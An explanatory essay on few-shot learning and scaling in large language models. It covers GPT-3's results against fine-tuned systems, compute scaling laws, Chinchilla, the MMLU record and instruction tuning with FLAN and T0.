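# Few-shot performance and scale in large language models, and whether scale alone can match fine-tuned systems

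## What few-shot performance, fine-tuning and scale mean

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Few-shot performance is how well such a model does a task when its prompt, the text it is given, contains a few worked examples and nobody has trained it on that task. Before 2020, researchers usually relied on fine-tuning, which means taking a general model and training it further on thousands of labelled examples of a single task. OpenAI then built GPT-3, which was ten times larger than any earlier model of its type. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that GPT-3 could do many tasks from the prompt alone, that larger versions did so better than smaller ones, and that it rivalled fine-tuned systems on some tests. How far these findings extend depends a good deal on how one defines "few-shot"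 and "scale".

### From pretraining to a prompt

Language models process text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 different tokens to turn 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word. A model's parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers inside it. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them.

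Pretraining sets the model's weights. Greene (2026) describes the procedure in *Compression and Intelligence*. Developers start with random weights and run a sequence of text through the model, which assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. They turn those probabilities into a loss, a number that is high when the model gave the actual text a low probability. Then they adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual text more likely, and repeat with the next sequence. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it, and pretraining can use hundreds of billions of tokens.

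Pretraining produces a base model, which is trained only to continue text. To get it to do a task, a user has to write a text whose likely continuation is the answer, which can be difficult. For example, the LAMBADA test asks for the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that the sentence must end there, so a base model also assigns probability to longer continuations that are good English. Brown and colleagues addressed this by rewriting the items as sentences with a blank at the end, each followed by an arrow and the missing word. After several such examples, the likely continuation is a single word.

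This kind of improvement, which comes from the prompt while the model's weights stay fixed, is called in-context learning. The word "learning" implies more than anyone had established in 2020. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it saw in pretraining.

### One task, done four ways

Suppose a model has to label film reviews as positive or negative, and the next review is "The jokes fall flat and the plot drags." The four settings differ in what text comes before that review and in whether the model's weights change.

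| Setting | What comes before the test review | Labelled reviews needed | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | An instruction: "Label the review positive or negative" | None | No |
| One-shot | The instruction and one example: "A joy from start to finish → positive" | One | No |
| Few-shot | Many such examples, with or without the instruction | Typically 10 to 100 | No |
| Fine-tuning | A separate round of training on labelled reviews | Typically thousands to hundreds of thousands | Yes |

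The figures for labelled data come from Brown and colleagues, and the few-shot figure understates how much a few-shot test can use. Each prompt holds 10 to 100 examples because that is how many fit in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. But the OpenAI team drew a new random set of examples from the task's training data for each test item. Where a separate development set existed, they also tried several numbers of examples on it and kept the best. Few-shot testing still needs far less labelled data than fine-tuning.

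A fine-tuned model may pick up accidental features of its training examples and do badly on other kinds of reviews. Zero-shot instructions can be ambiguous. Even a person asked for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash might not know which columns to include. A low zero-shot score can therefore mean that the model lacks the skill or only that the request was unclear. Examples in the prompt help with both problems, so the few-shot gain, a model's few-shot score minus its zero-shot score on the same task, combines the two effects. GPT-3 gained 6.9 points on the trivia test TriviaQA (64.3% to 71.2%), but we can't tell from these scores alone how much of the gain came from showing the model the expected format.

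*A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) collects evidence that few-shot scores shift with the prompt template, the choice of examples and even their order, so a score describes a model together with a particular prompt. The survey also notes that "few-shot learning" in machine learning generally has long meant updating a model's weights on a small labelled set, whereas in the GPT-3 literature the weights don't change.

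### Scoring a multiple-choice answer

Many benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions researchers use to compare models, are multiple choice. To test a base model on one, the tester puts each candidate answer after the question in turn, reads off the probability the model gives it, and counts the most probable candidate as the model's choice, so the model doesn't need to write anything. In the notation of Dong and colleagues, the prediction for a question x is whichever of the candidate answers y₁ to yₘ has the highest P(yⱼ | C, x), where C is a set of instructions and examples.

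Comparing the probabilities of whole answers tends to favor short ones, because each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below one. Suppose the question is "What does a barometer measure?", the options are "temperature" and "air pressure", and each word is one token. If the model gives "temperature" a probability of 0.25, "air" 0.3, and "pressure" 0.8 after "air", then "air pressure" gets 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and scores just below "temperature". Brown and colleagues mostly compared the probability per token instead. For "air pressure" that is the square root of 0.24, about 0.49, so the right answer scores well above "temperature".

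On three datasets they used another correction because it raised scores on the development set. They divided the probability of each answer after the question by its probability after a bare "Answer:", which adjusts for phrases that are common everywhere. Other testers compute the perplexity (defined below) of the entire sequence of prompt, question and answer, or the probability of the question given each answer. One model can therefore get several different scores on the same questions, and comparisons between models are less reliable when their scoring rules differ.

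### Log-perplexity

The loss that pretraining reduces has a standard form, with the interchangeable names log-perplexity and cross-entropy. For each token in a text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take its natural logarithm and flip the sign. Then average over all the tokens:

L = −(1/T) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T]

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains perplexity with the sentence "I really like chocolate". With invented probabilities, a model might give "really" a probability of 0.5 after "I", then give "like" 0.25 and "chocolate" 0.4. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.92. Their average, about 1.0, is the log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to that power, about 2.7.

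The model was roughly as unsure as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257 would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a log-perplexity of 10.8, and a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0. With base-2 logarithms, the average is in bits (1.44 per token in the example), and Greene shows that a compression program built on the model could shrink the text to almost exactly that many bits per token. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, accordingly describes pretraining as training a compressor. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the essay disclosed the log-perplexity of the company's base models going back to GPT-3.5.

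Two models' log-perplexities are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, split into tokens the same way, and neither model should have trained on that text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a worry that the values on OpenAI's curve may not be comparable, since the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Log-perplexity also measures only next-token prediction, so whether a lower value brings better answers to questions has to be tested separately.

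### Compute and the power law

Scale has three components: the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the compute C, which is the count of arithmetic operations spent on training. A simple approximation ties them together:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, this gives about 3 × 10²³ operations.

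Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of very different sizes and found that loss falls with compute along a smooth curve, provided that the developer divides the compute sensibly between parameters and tokens:

L(C) = (C_c / C)^α

L is the log-perplexity on held-out text, C is the training compute, and C_c is a fitted constant that depends on the tokenizer and has no deeper meaning. The exponent α determines how quickly the loss falls as compute grows, and is estimated at about 0.05. The curve is a straight line on log-log axes. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, or 0.97, and ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, roughly a million.

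Even that assumes the line stays straight, which it cannot do for ever, because natural text is partly unpredictable and no model can reach a loss of zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote the floor into the formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have. The next term is the extra loss from limited model size, which shrinks as N grows, and the last is the extra loss from limited training, which shrinks as D grows. A, B and the two exponents are fitted numbers, and this α is not the same as the α above. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating such laws as local fits to a range of experiments, since different ranges give different slopes.

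The two teams also disagreed about how to use more compute. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times as large and training it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues, after training more than 400 models, recommended increasing both in equal proportion, to about 3.2 times each. They attributed much of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of one training schedule, designed for a long run, for every model, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. To test their recommendation, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same compute budget as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

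Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, whereas GPT-3 was trained on only 1.7. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of scaling laws, found that published studies still reach different conclusions about the best ratio. Developers now train with well over 20 tokens per parameter. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the Chinchilla amount. By the formula above, that took about twenty times GPT-3's compute, though the model has well under half as many parameters.

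The meaning of "larger" depends on the experiment. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens each. The larger models therefore had more parameters and used more compute, both rising 1,400-fold across the range, but were not trained on more text.

### What counts as scale alone

"Scale alone" means more pretraining of the same kind, with no post-training and no extra inference compute, which is the computation a model spends on a long written chain of reasoning before it answers. Post-training includes fine-tuning, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. In instruction tuning, developers train a pretrained model on many tasks written as instructions so that it can handle tasks outside that set. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good outputs of its own, such as correct solutions. Examples in the prompt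 are allowed because they do not change the model's weights.

A pair of OpenAI models shows what a looser definition would hide. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, crediting much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Since o3 also reasons at length before answering, it departs from scale alone twice over. Pretraining loss cannot register any of this. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the point that the measure does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage at all. (This is the Jared Kaplan of the 2020 scaling laws, now chief science officer at Anthropic.)

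A base model can reach a lower loss because its developers used more compute, chose better text or improved the training method. Raschka expects some future gains to come from unglamorous decisions such as how much code to include in the training data, and would like to see OpenAI's curve plotted against training compute instead of dates. Until someone does that, a loss that falls from one release to the next is evidence about pretraining in general but only weak evidence about scale.

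A defender of scale can reply that the strict definition is too narrow. Pachocki sees the other techniques as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that pretraining creates. If so, much of o3's score is due to pretraining too. He may be right, but this is a claim about what caused the gains, and a definition that counted every later gain as scale would simply assume it is true.

### Four views and the questions between them

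Researchers have drawn four lessons from GPT-3. Some think scale is enough, because more pretraining keeps lowering the loss, task scores improve as it falls, and later methods mainly bring out abilities the model already has. Others think scale helps only with further general training, because a base model can make little use of what it has learned until developers train it on many kinds of task. A third group holds the older view that a model fine-tuned on a task's own examples will keep beating a prompted one, even a much larger one. A fourth thinks benchmark curves overstate the effect of scale, since some of the rise comes from scoring choices and from contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training text.

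Researchers disagree on four questions. Do larger models learn more from the prompt, or do they just start from a higher zero-shot score? Can a prompted general model match a system trained for the task? Does a lower pretraining loss predict better benchmark scores? And how much of the progress on hard benchmarks comes from scale, after accounting for post-training and inference compute?

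## The view that scale is enough

People who think scale is enough claim that a model's abilities come from scale, but not that a raw base model makes a good product.

The idea is older than GPT-3. Its best-known statement is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay on seventy years of AI research. Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, concluded that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform others by a wide margin, because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers tend to plan a project as if their computing power were fixed, and under that assumption building in human knowledge of the problem is one of the few ways to improve a system. But soon after a typical project ends, far more computing power becomes available, and a method that can use it overtakes the hand-built one.

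*The Bitter Lesson* uses computer chess as an example. The system that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which dismayed the many researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. Sutton advises designers to stop writing their own ideas about space, objects or symmetry into their systems, because the world is too complex for that, and to build in only methods that let a system discover such things.

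The essay supports a broader claim than "scale alone", which excludes inference compute. A chess program that searches deeply uses its compute while playing, which corresponds to inference in a language model. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called it an open question whether language models illustrate his lesson, because they use enormous computation but also depend on human-written text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to do better.

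### From predicting text to general ability

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made the argument specific to language models in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay that appeared shortly after GPT-3. In its strong form, the hypothesis holds that once developers have an architecture that works at any size, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the training data.

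On this view, predicting human writing well requires knowledge and reasoning, because writers rely constantly on facts, logic, cause and effect, and guesses about what other people want. A model can at first lower its loss by learning simple patterns, such as which words are common and which word usually follows another. Once it has exhausted those, it can keep lowering its loss only by acquiring knowledge or the ability to reason.

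In the sentence "The 14:05 train takes 50 minutes, so it arrives at 14:55", a model that knows how timetables look but cannot add might spread its probability for the final minutes evenly over the sixty possibilities. If the minutes form one token, the loss on that token is log₂ 60, or 5.9 bits (a quantity that Greene calls surprisal). A model that can do the sum might give "55" a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.07 bits. The reduction in loss on one sentence is tiny, but hundreds of billions of tokens contain many sentences that are easier to predict with arithmetic, and others that are easier to predict with knowledge of geography or an understanding of motives.

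This shows that reasoning would lower the loss, but not that a model will learn to reason at any size a developer can afford to train. Most tokens need no reasoning, and a model might do better for a long time by memorising more facts. Brown and colleagues raised a related worry, that a falling loss might reflect only the modelling of spurious details in the training text. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

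### Eight models trained alike

The GPT-3 experiment was well suited to the question because OpenAI changed little besides size between models. All eight had the same basic design as GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model of 2019, with a modified attention pattern. They also had the same 2,048-token window and trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture. Filtered web pages made up 60% of that mixture, a curated set of linked web pages 22%, two collections of books 16%, and English Wikipedia 3%. OpenAI sampled more often from the sources it considered better, so training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered web text. These choices affect the quality of all eight models but cannot explain the differences between them.

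Compute, estimated as C ≈ 6ND, ranges from 2.3 × 10²⁰ operations (FLOP) for the smallest model to 3.15 × 10²³ for the largest. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so the ratio of tokens to parameters falls from 2,400 for the smallest (300 billion divided by 125 million) to 1.7 for the largest. The table also lists each model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a trivia test that models must answer from memory.

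| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter | TriviaQA zero-shot (%) | TriviaQA few-shot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 2,400 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| 350 million | 6.3 × 10²⁰ | 857 | 7.6 | 16.3 |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 395 | 14.0 | 26.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 231 | 19.7 | 32.1 |
| 2.7 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 111 | 31.3 | 42.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 45 | 38.7 | 51.6 |
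| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 23 | 41.8 | 57.5 |
| 175 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 1.7 | 64.3 | 71.2 |

With 64 examples in the prompt, accuracy rose with every increase in model size, by about seven and a half points per doubling of parameters up to 13 billion and a little under four points per doubling after that. Brown and colleagues took the smooth rise as a sign that larger models keep absorbing knowledge from the training text. Without fine-tuning, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than the 50.1% of Google's T5, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the task.

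The paper's broadest claim is that, averaged over 42 benchmarks that report accuracy, the zero-shot score rises steadily with model size and the few-shot score rises faster. The team warned against treating that average as a rigorous benchmark, but the same pattern appears in SuperGLUE, a standard set of eight language-understanding tasks. From the smallest model to the largest, the average zero-shot score on SuperGLUE's development set rose 17.6 points, from 40.6 to 58.2, and the average few-shot score rose 23 points, from 50.2 to 73.2. TriviaQA departs from the pattern at the largest size. The gain from adding examples fell from 15.7 points at 13 billion parameters to 6.9 at 175 billion, because the largest model already did so well without them.

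Invented puzzles give cleaner evidence, since the training text is unlikely to contain them. In one, the model has to recover a word that has a random punctuation mark or space between each pair of letters. Given 100 examples, the smallest model solved 0.1% of these, the 6.7-billion-parameter model 11%, the 13-billion one 27%, and the largest 67%. Without examples, the largest model solved only 8%, so most of its success depended on the examples. Scale did not help with another puzzle, reading words spelled backwards. No model succeeded more than 0.5% of the time, possibly because the models process fragments of words instead of letters.

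OpenAI also had around 80 participants per model read short news articles and judge whether a human or a machine had written each one. They were right 76% of the time for the smallest model's articles and 52% for the largest's, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy clearly tended to fall as model size increased, although the 760-million-parameter model's articles were easier to spot than the 350-million-parameter model's.

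In early 2020 Bisk and colleagues noted that doubling model size had raised the best score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, by only 1.5 points. They argued that growing hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3, ten times the size of the previous record holder, then beat its score by 8 points zero-shot and by 18 points few-shot. Much of the few-shot gain came from a better way of posing the question, since even the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, with examples in its prompt, beat the earlier 17-billion-parameter record holder by 10 points. The smallest GPT-3 model, however, scored 21 points worse with examples than without.

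### GPT-3 against the best systems of 2020

The results were much more mixed on whether a prompted model can rival one trained for the task. The table compares few-shot GPT-3 with the best earlier score that Brown and colleagues list for each task, except on Natural Questions, where the comparison is with the best score by a system that cannot look up documents.

| Task | What the model must do | GPT-3 few-shot | Earlier system |
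|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 86.4 | 68.0 (Microsoft's Turing-NLG, not fine-tuned on the task) |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 71.2 | 68.0 (fine-tuned, looks up documents) |
| Natural Questions | Answer real search queries | 29.9 | 36.6 (fine-tuned, no lookup) |
| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect | 92.0 | 94.8 (fine-tuned) |
| SuperGLUE | Average over eight tasks, COPA included | 71.8 | 89.0 (fine-tuned) |
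| ARC-Challenge | Answer hard school science questions | 51.5 | 78.5 (fine-tuned) |
| RACE-h | Answer high-school reading questions | 46.8 | 90.0 (fine-tuned) |
| WiC | Judge whether a word means the same in two sentences | 49.4 | 76.1 (fine-tuned) |

The opponents are of different kinds, which matters for reading the table. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat a system that could search 21 million documents, and the best fine-tuned model without that help scored only 60.5. On Natural Questions, a system with document search reached 44.5, so GPT-3 trailed further there than the table suggests. LAMBADA's earlier record belonged to another general language model, so GPT-3's largest win says nothing about fine-tuning. (The OpenAI team also found test questions in GPT-3's training text, though removing them changed few scores.)

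The SuperGLUE result is the most useful for weighing scale against labelled data. GPT-3's prompts held 32 examples for each of the eight tasks, 256 in all, and it scored 71.8. BERT-Large, a Google model of roughly 300 million parameters, scored 69.0 after training on 125,000 labelled SuperGLUE examples. GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to overtake it on the overall score. Counting 256 labels slightly favours GPT-3, because for most of the tasks the testers drew a fresh set of 32 examples for every question, so the whole test used more labels. Still, GPT-3 scored slightly higher with about 500 times fewer labels and more than 500 times the parameters. A supporter of scale can fairly describe this as trading labels for pretraining, which has to happen only once for all tasks.

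Scale did not make up for the lack of fine-tuning on every task. GPT-3 beat BERT-Large on four of the eight SuperGLUE tasks and lost on the others. On WiC it did no better than chance, although Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the question. They noticed that its weak tasks often involved comparing two sentences, such as deciding whether one follows from the other. It also scored barely half the record on RACE-h.

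Proponents of scale usually argue that because GPT-3 was an existing method made bigger, its losses to specialised systems matter less than whether scores were still rising with model size. Few-shot accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 1.7% for the smallest model to 21% at 13 billion parameters and 29.9% at 175 billion, with no sign of a plateau.

But slopes can also be discouraging. On ARC-Challenge, going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters raised the few-shot score from 44.8 to 51.5, or about 1.8 points per doubling. At that rate, closing the 27-point gap to the best fine-tuned system would have taken fifteen more doublings, which means a model about 30,000 times the size of GPT-3. But GPT-4 scored 96.3% with 25 examples in the prompt, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI did not publish the model's size, but it could not have had the five quadrillion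 parameters that the extrapolation implied. The extrapolation failed because it counted only parameters, and within two years of GPT-3 researchers at DeepMind had shown how much performance depends on other factors.

### What Gopher and Chinchilla changed

DeepMind repeated the size experiment on a wider set of tasks. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) trained six models with 44 million to 280 billion parameters and evaluated them on 152 tasks. The largest, Gopher, beat earlier language models on most of the tasks where they could be compared. Scale helped most with reading comprehension, fact-checking and identifying toxic language, and less with logical and mathematical reasoning.

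That ordering fits the idea that models absorb text during pretraining. Checking a claim about a historical event depends mainly on what a model has stored, and a larger model stores more. A multi-step calculation requires getting every step right in sequence, and a base model that must answer at once has little room to work through them. This is a problem for the strong scaling hypothesis, under which reasoning should emerge too. A supporter can reply that reasoning would simply emerge later. Since then, the largest improvements in mathematics have come with reinforcement learning and long written reasoning, which go beyond scale alone.

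DeepMind's next result supported the scale view more than it weakened it. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and a similar compute budget. It was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about 1.1 for Gopher. On RACE-h, where both teams used the same prompt format, Hoffmann and colleagues reported 82.3% for Chinchilla and 71.6% for Gopher.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter also shows how OpenAI could have spent GPT-3's compute better. If D = 20N, the approximation C ≈ 6ND becomes

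C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

and solving for N with C = 3.15 × 10²³ gives about 51 billion parameters, trained on about one trillion tokens. GPT-3 had more than three times as many parameters and less than a third of the text. Among the eight models, only the one with 13 billion parameters was close to the recommended ratio. The step from there to 175 billion used thirteen times the compute with no additional text at all.

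The GPT-3 curves measure the effect of adding parameters while the training text stays fixed, so for the largest models they probably understate what the same compute could have achieved. The slowdown on TriviaQA beyond 13 billion parameters fits this explanation, though scores also tend to flatten as the remaining questions get harder. After Chinchilla, parameter count alone was a poor measure of how much pretraining a model had received, so "larger" had to mean trained with more compute, divided sensibly between parameters and text.

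Saving the hypothesis this way makes text a limit. By the same formula, a model trained with a hundred times GPT-3's compute should have about 510 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, ten times what the formula gives for GPT-3's own compute. Each further hundredfold increase in compute needs ten times as much text again, and the supply of good human writing does not grow at that rate. The hypothesis that scale is enough therefore depends on an assumption about data that the essays of 2019 and 2020 hardly needed to discuss.

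### The MMLU record

MMLU has the longest-running public record of general models' scores on a single test. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* introduced it in 2020, with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history, computer science and law. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% on average. Most models of the time scored close to that. The largest GPT-3 model beat chance by almost 20 percentage points on average, but was still well short of expert level in every subject.

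The early part of the record consists of base models, each with a few examples in the prompt.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 43.9 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 60.0 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 67.5 |

From GPT-3 to Chinchilla, MMLU scores rose by almost 24 points while training compute less than doubled. Scale alone cannot account for a rise that steep. Gopher had 1.6 times GPT-3's parameters and the same number of training tokens, yet scored 16 points higher. DeepMind had assembled its own training text for Gopher, and the better text probably explains much of that gain. Chinchilla scored another 7.5 points higher, mostly because DeepMind divided a similar compute budget differently between parameters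 and training tokens. None of the three models had any post-training, so these results support the claim that pretraining creates these abilities, but they give less support to the claim that scale alone does.

GPT-4 then scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023. Its developers had post-trained it, so that score alone doesn't show how much came from pretraining. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also compares the base and post-trained models on the multiple-choice parts of a set of human exams, where they averaged 73.7% and 74.0%. Post-training therefore added almost nothing on questions that mostly test knowledge. This is the best available evidence that methods applied after pretraining only harness abilities the model already has. But these questions need only a single answer, so we can infer little from the result about long tasks such as fixing a bug in a large program.

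Leading models passed 90% on MMLU in late 2024, about the level that the test's makers expected of human experts. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so better models have little room to raise their scores. Some of the highest-scoring models also reason at length before answering, so the last few points do not measure pretraining alone. The test can no longer distinguish the best models, and developers have moved on to harder tests.

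### The claim in 2026

The view has changed since Gwern's essay, partly because the industry adopted so much of it. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a post by a researcher who has trained models, describes the belief that bigger models with more compute get better as the foundation of the AI industry, but cautions that it is harder to put into practice than it sounds. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that scaling laws are useful because they make progress predictable even though returns diminish. This claim is more modest than the strong hypothesis. A developer who can forecast that ten times the compute will lower the loss by about 11% can decide whether it is worth paying for, but can't tell from the forecast which abilities the model will gain.

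Pachocki makes the more ambitious claim that other techniques mostly harness what pretraining creates. He contrasts this with ordinary software, which developers build from many techniques aimed at specific capabilities. Later in the essay, in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki calls progress on compression the main way in which "new surprising capabilities emerge". He expects further transformative capabilities as OpenAI's loss continues to fall, but admits he does not know what they will be.

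That admission weakens the claim as a forecast. If nobody can say in advance which ability will appear at which loss, a supporter can credit almost any new ability to pretraining after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, similarly complained that no one had predicted which capabilities would fall where on OpenAI's chart of past models.

Mowshowitz bases a more specific objection on figures that Pachocki published. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes these figures as the losses of 13 base models on text from OpenAI's own codebase. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are almost three years apart, but their pretraining losses differ little. OpenAI's models improved a great deal over that period, so Mowshowitz concludes that the progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training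 and the shift to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3.

Pachocki's reference to harnessing suggests a possible answer, since it implies that the ability already existed. GPT-4's pretraining may have created more ability than its developers could draw out in 2023. If so, the next three years went into using it. Mowshowitz's evidence is consistent with this account, but it is equally consistent with post-training having created new abilities, and the published curve cannot distinguish the two. A better test would give base models with very different losses the same post-training and compare the results. The gap between the models should persist or widen if the harnessing account is right, and shrink if post-training creates most of the ability.

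OpenAI has also made a broader argument, closer to Sutton's than to Gwern's. *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reported that large-scale reinforcement learning follows the same trend as GPT pretraining, in that more compute gives better performance. For o3, the company increased both training compute and reasoning at the time of use by another order of magnitude and still saw clear gains. If that trend holds, developers can add compute to pretraining, reinforcement learning, and reasoning at the time of use. All three would count as successes for general methods that exploit computation, as *The Bitter Lesson* argues for. Gains from the last two don't support the narrower claim that more pretraining is enough by itself.

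## The view that scale pays off only with further general training

Supporters of this view accept most of the case for pretraining, but they think users cannot access much of what a base model has learned until developers train it further. They therefore consider scale necessary but not sufficient.

GPT-3 did much worse zero-shot than few-shot on reading comprehension, question answering and similar tasks. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) started from this gap in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, and suggested that a bare instruction may look too unlike the pretraining text for a base model to continue it well.

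GPT-3's performance also depended on how the prompt was worded. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, gave GPT-3 ten differently worded prompts for RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-3 scored 58.8% with the wording that OpenAI had published. Its median score with the other nine was 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

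### Instruction tuning, step by step

Wei and colleagues at Google built a model called FLAN from a 137-billion-parameter base model. They sorted 62 public datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that turn a labelled example into an instruction and an answer. A translation template might begin "Please translate this sentence to French". Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a film review instead of classifying one. They then continued training the base model on a mixture of all the datasets, with at most 30,000 examples from each. This further training took less than 2% as many steps as pretraining.

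To find out whether FLAN could follow instructions for a new kind of task, the team held out whole clusters of tasks, since good scores on the tasks it was trained on would only have shown that fine-tuning works. Before testing natural language inference, the type of task that RTE belongs to, they trained a model on a mixture with no inference datasets. They also removed the paraphrase cluster, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is so similar. Each cluster they tested needed a separately trained model.

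Zero-shot FLAN outperformed zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on 10 of them it also outperformed few-shot GPT-3. These counts use whichever template did best on a development set. They also overstate the effect of instruction tuning, because Google pretrained FLAN's base model on 2.49 trillion tokens, eight times as many as GPT-3, using about 6.5 times GPT-3's compute by the approximation C ≈ 6ND. It is fairer to compare FLAN with the same base model before instruction tuning, and FLAN did better than that model on most datasets.

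FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks. Many such tasks require the model to finish a sentence, which pretraining already trains it to do, so an instruction adds little.

Wei and colleagues ran further experiments to find where the gain comes from. When they repeated the training with the same examples but without the instructions, scores on held-out clusters fell substantially, so practice on many tasks was not enough by itself. They also increased the number of training clusters from one to seven, and average performance on the held-out tasks rose with almost every addition and showed no sign of levelling off.

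In the third experiment, the most relevant to the question of scale, the team instruction-tuned models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. The two largest improved substantially on held-out tasks, while the others got worse. One possible explanation is that learning about 40 tasks uses up a small model's capacity, while a large model has room to learn both the tasks and how to follow instructions. If that were true in general, instruction tuning would work only on sufficiently large models.

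### T0 and the size threshold

Sanh and colleagues, working at the same time, found no such threshold. Their model, T0, had 11 billion parameters, a sixteenth as many as GPT-3. They held out four types of task from the training of a single model: inference, pronoun resolution, sentence completion and word-sense disambiguation. T0 matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. The training also improved a version with 3 billion parameters, well below the size at which FLAN's method had hurt performance.

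Sanh and colleagues offered two possible reasons for the disagreement. T0 started from T5, which Google had pretrained mainly by hiding pieces of text and having the model fill them in. That objective may produce a better starting point at small sizes than next-token prediction does. T0's prompts were also more varied, with contributions from 36 people at 24 institutions. One prompt for spotting duplicate questions, for example, has the user pose as a Quora administrator deciding whether to merge two posts. Neither team tested these explanations separately, so the disagreement shows only that the size at which instruction tuning starts to help depends on the base model and the training data, and that 68 billion parameters is not a general minimum.

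T0 is also weaker evidence against scale than its size suggests. Its base model was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, or 100 per parameter, whereas GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 per parameter. By the rough compute formula, T0's pretraining used about a quarter of GPT-3's compute. So T0 overcame a fourfold gap in compute, which is impressive but much smaller than the sixteenfold gap in parameters.

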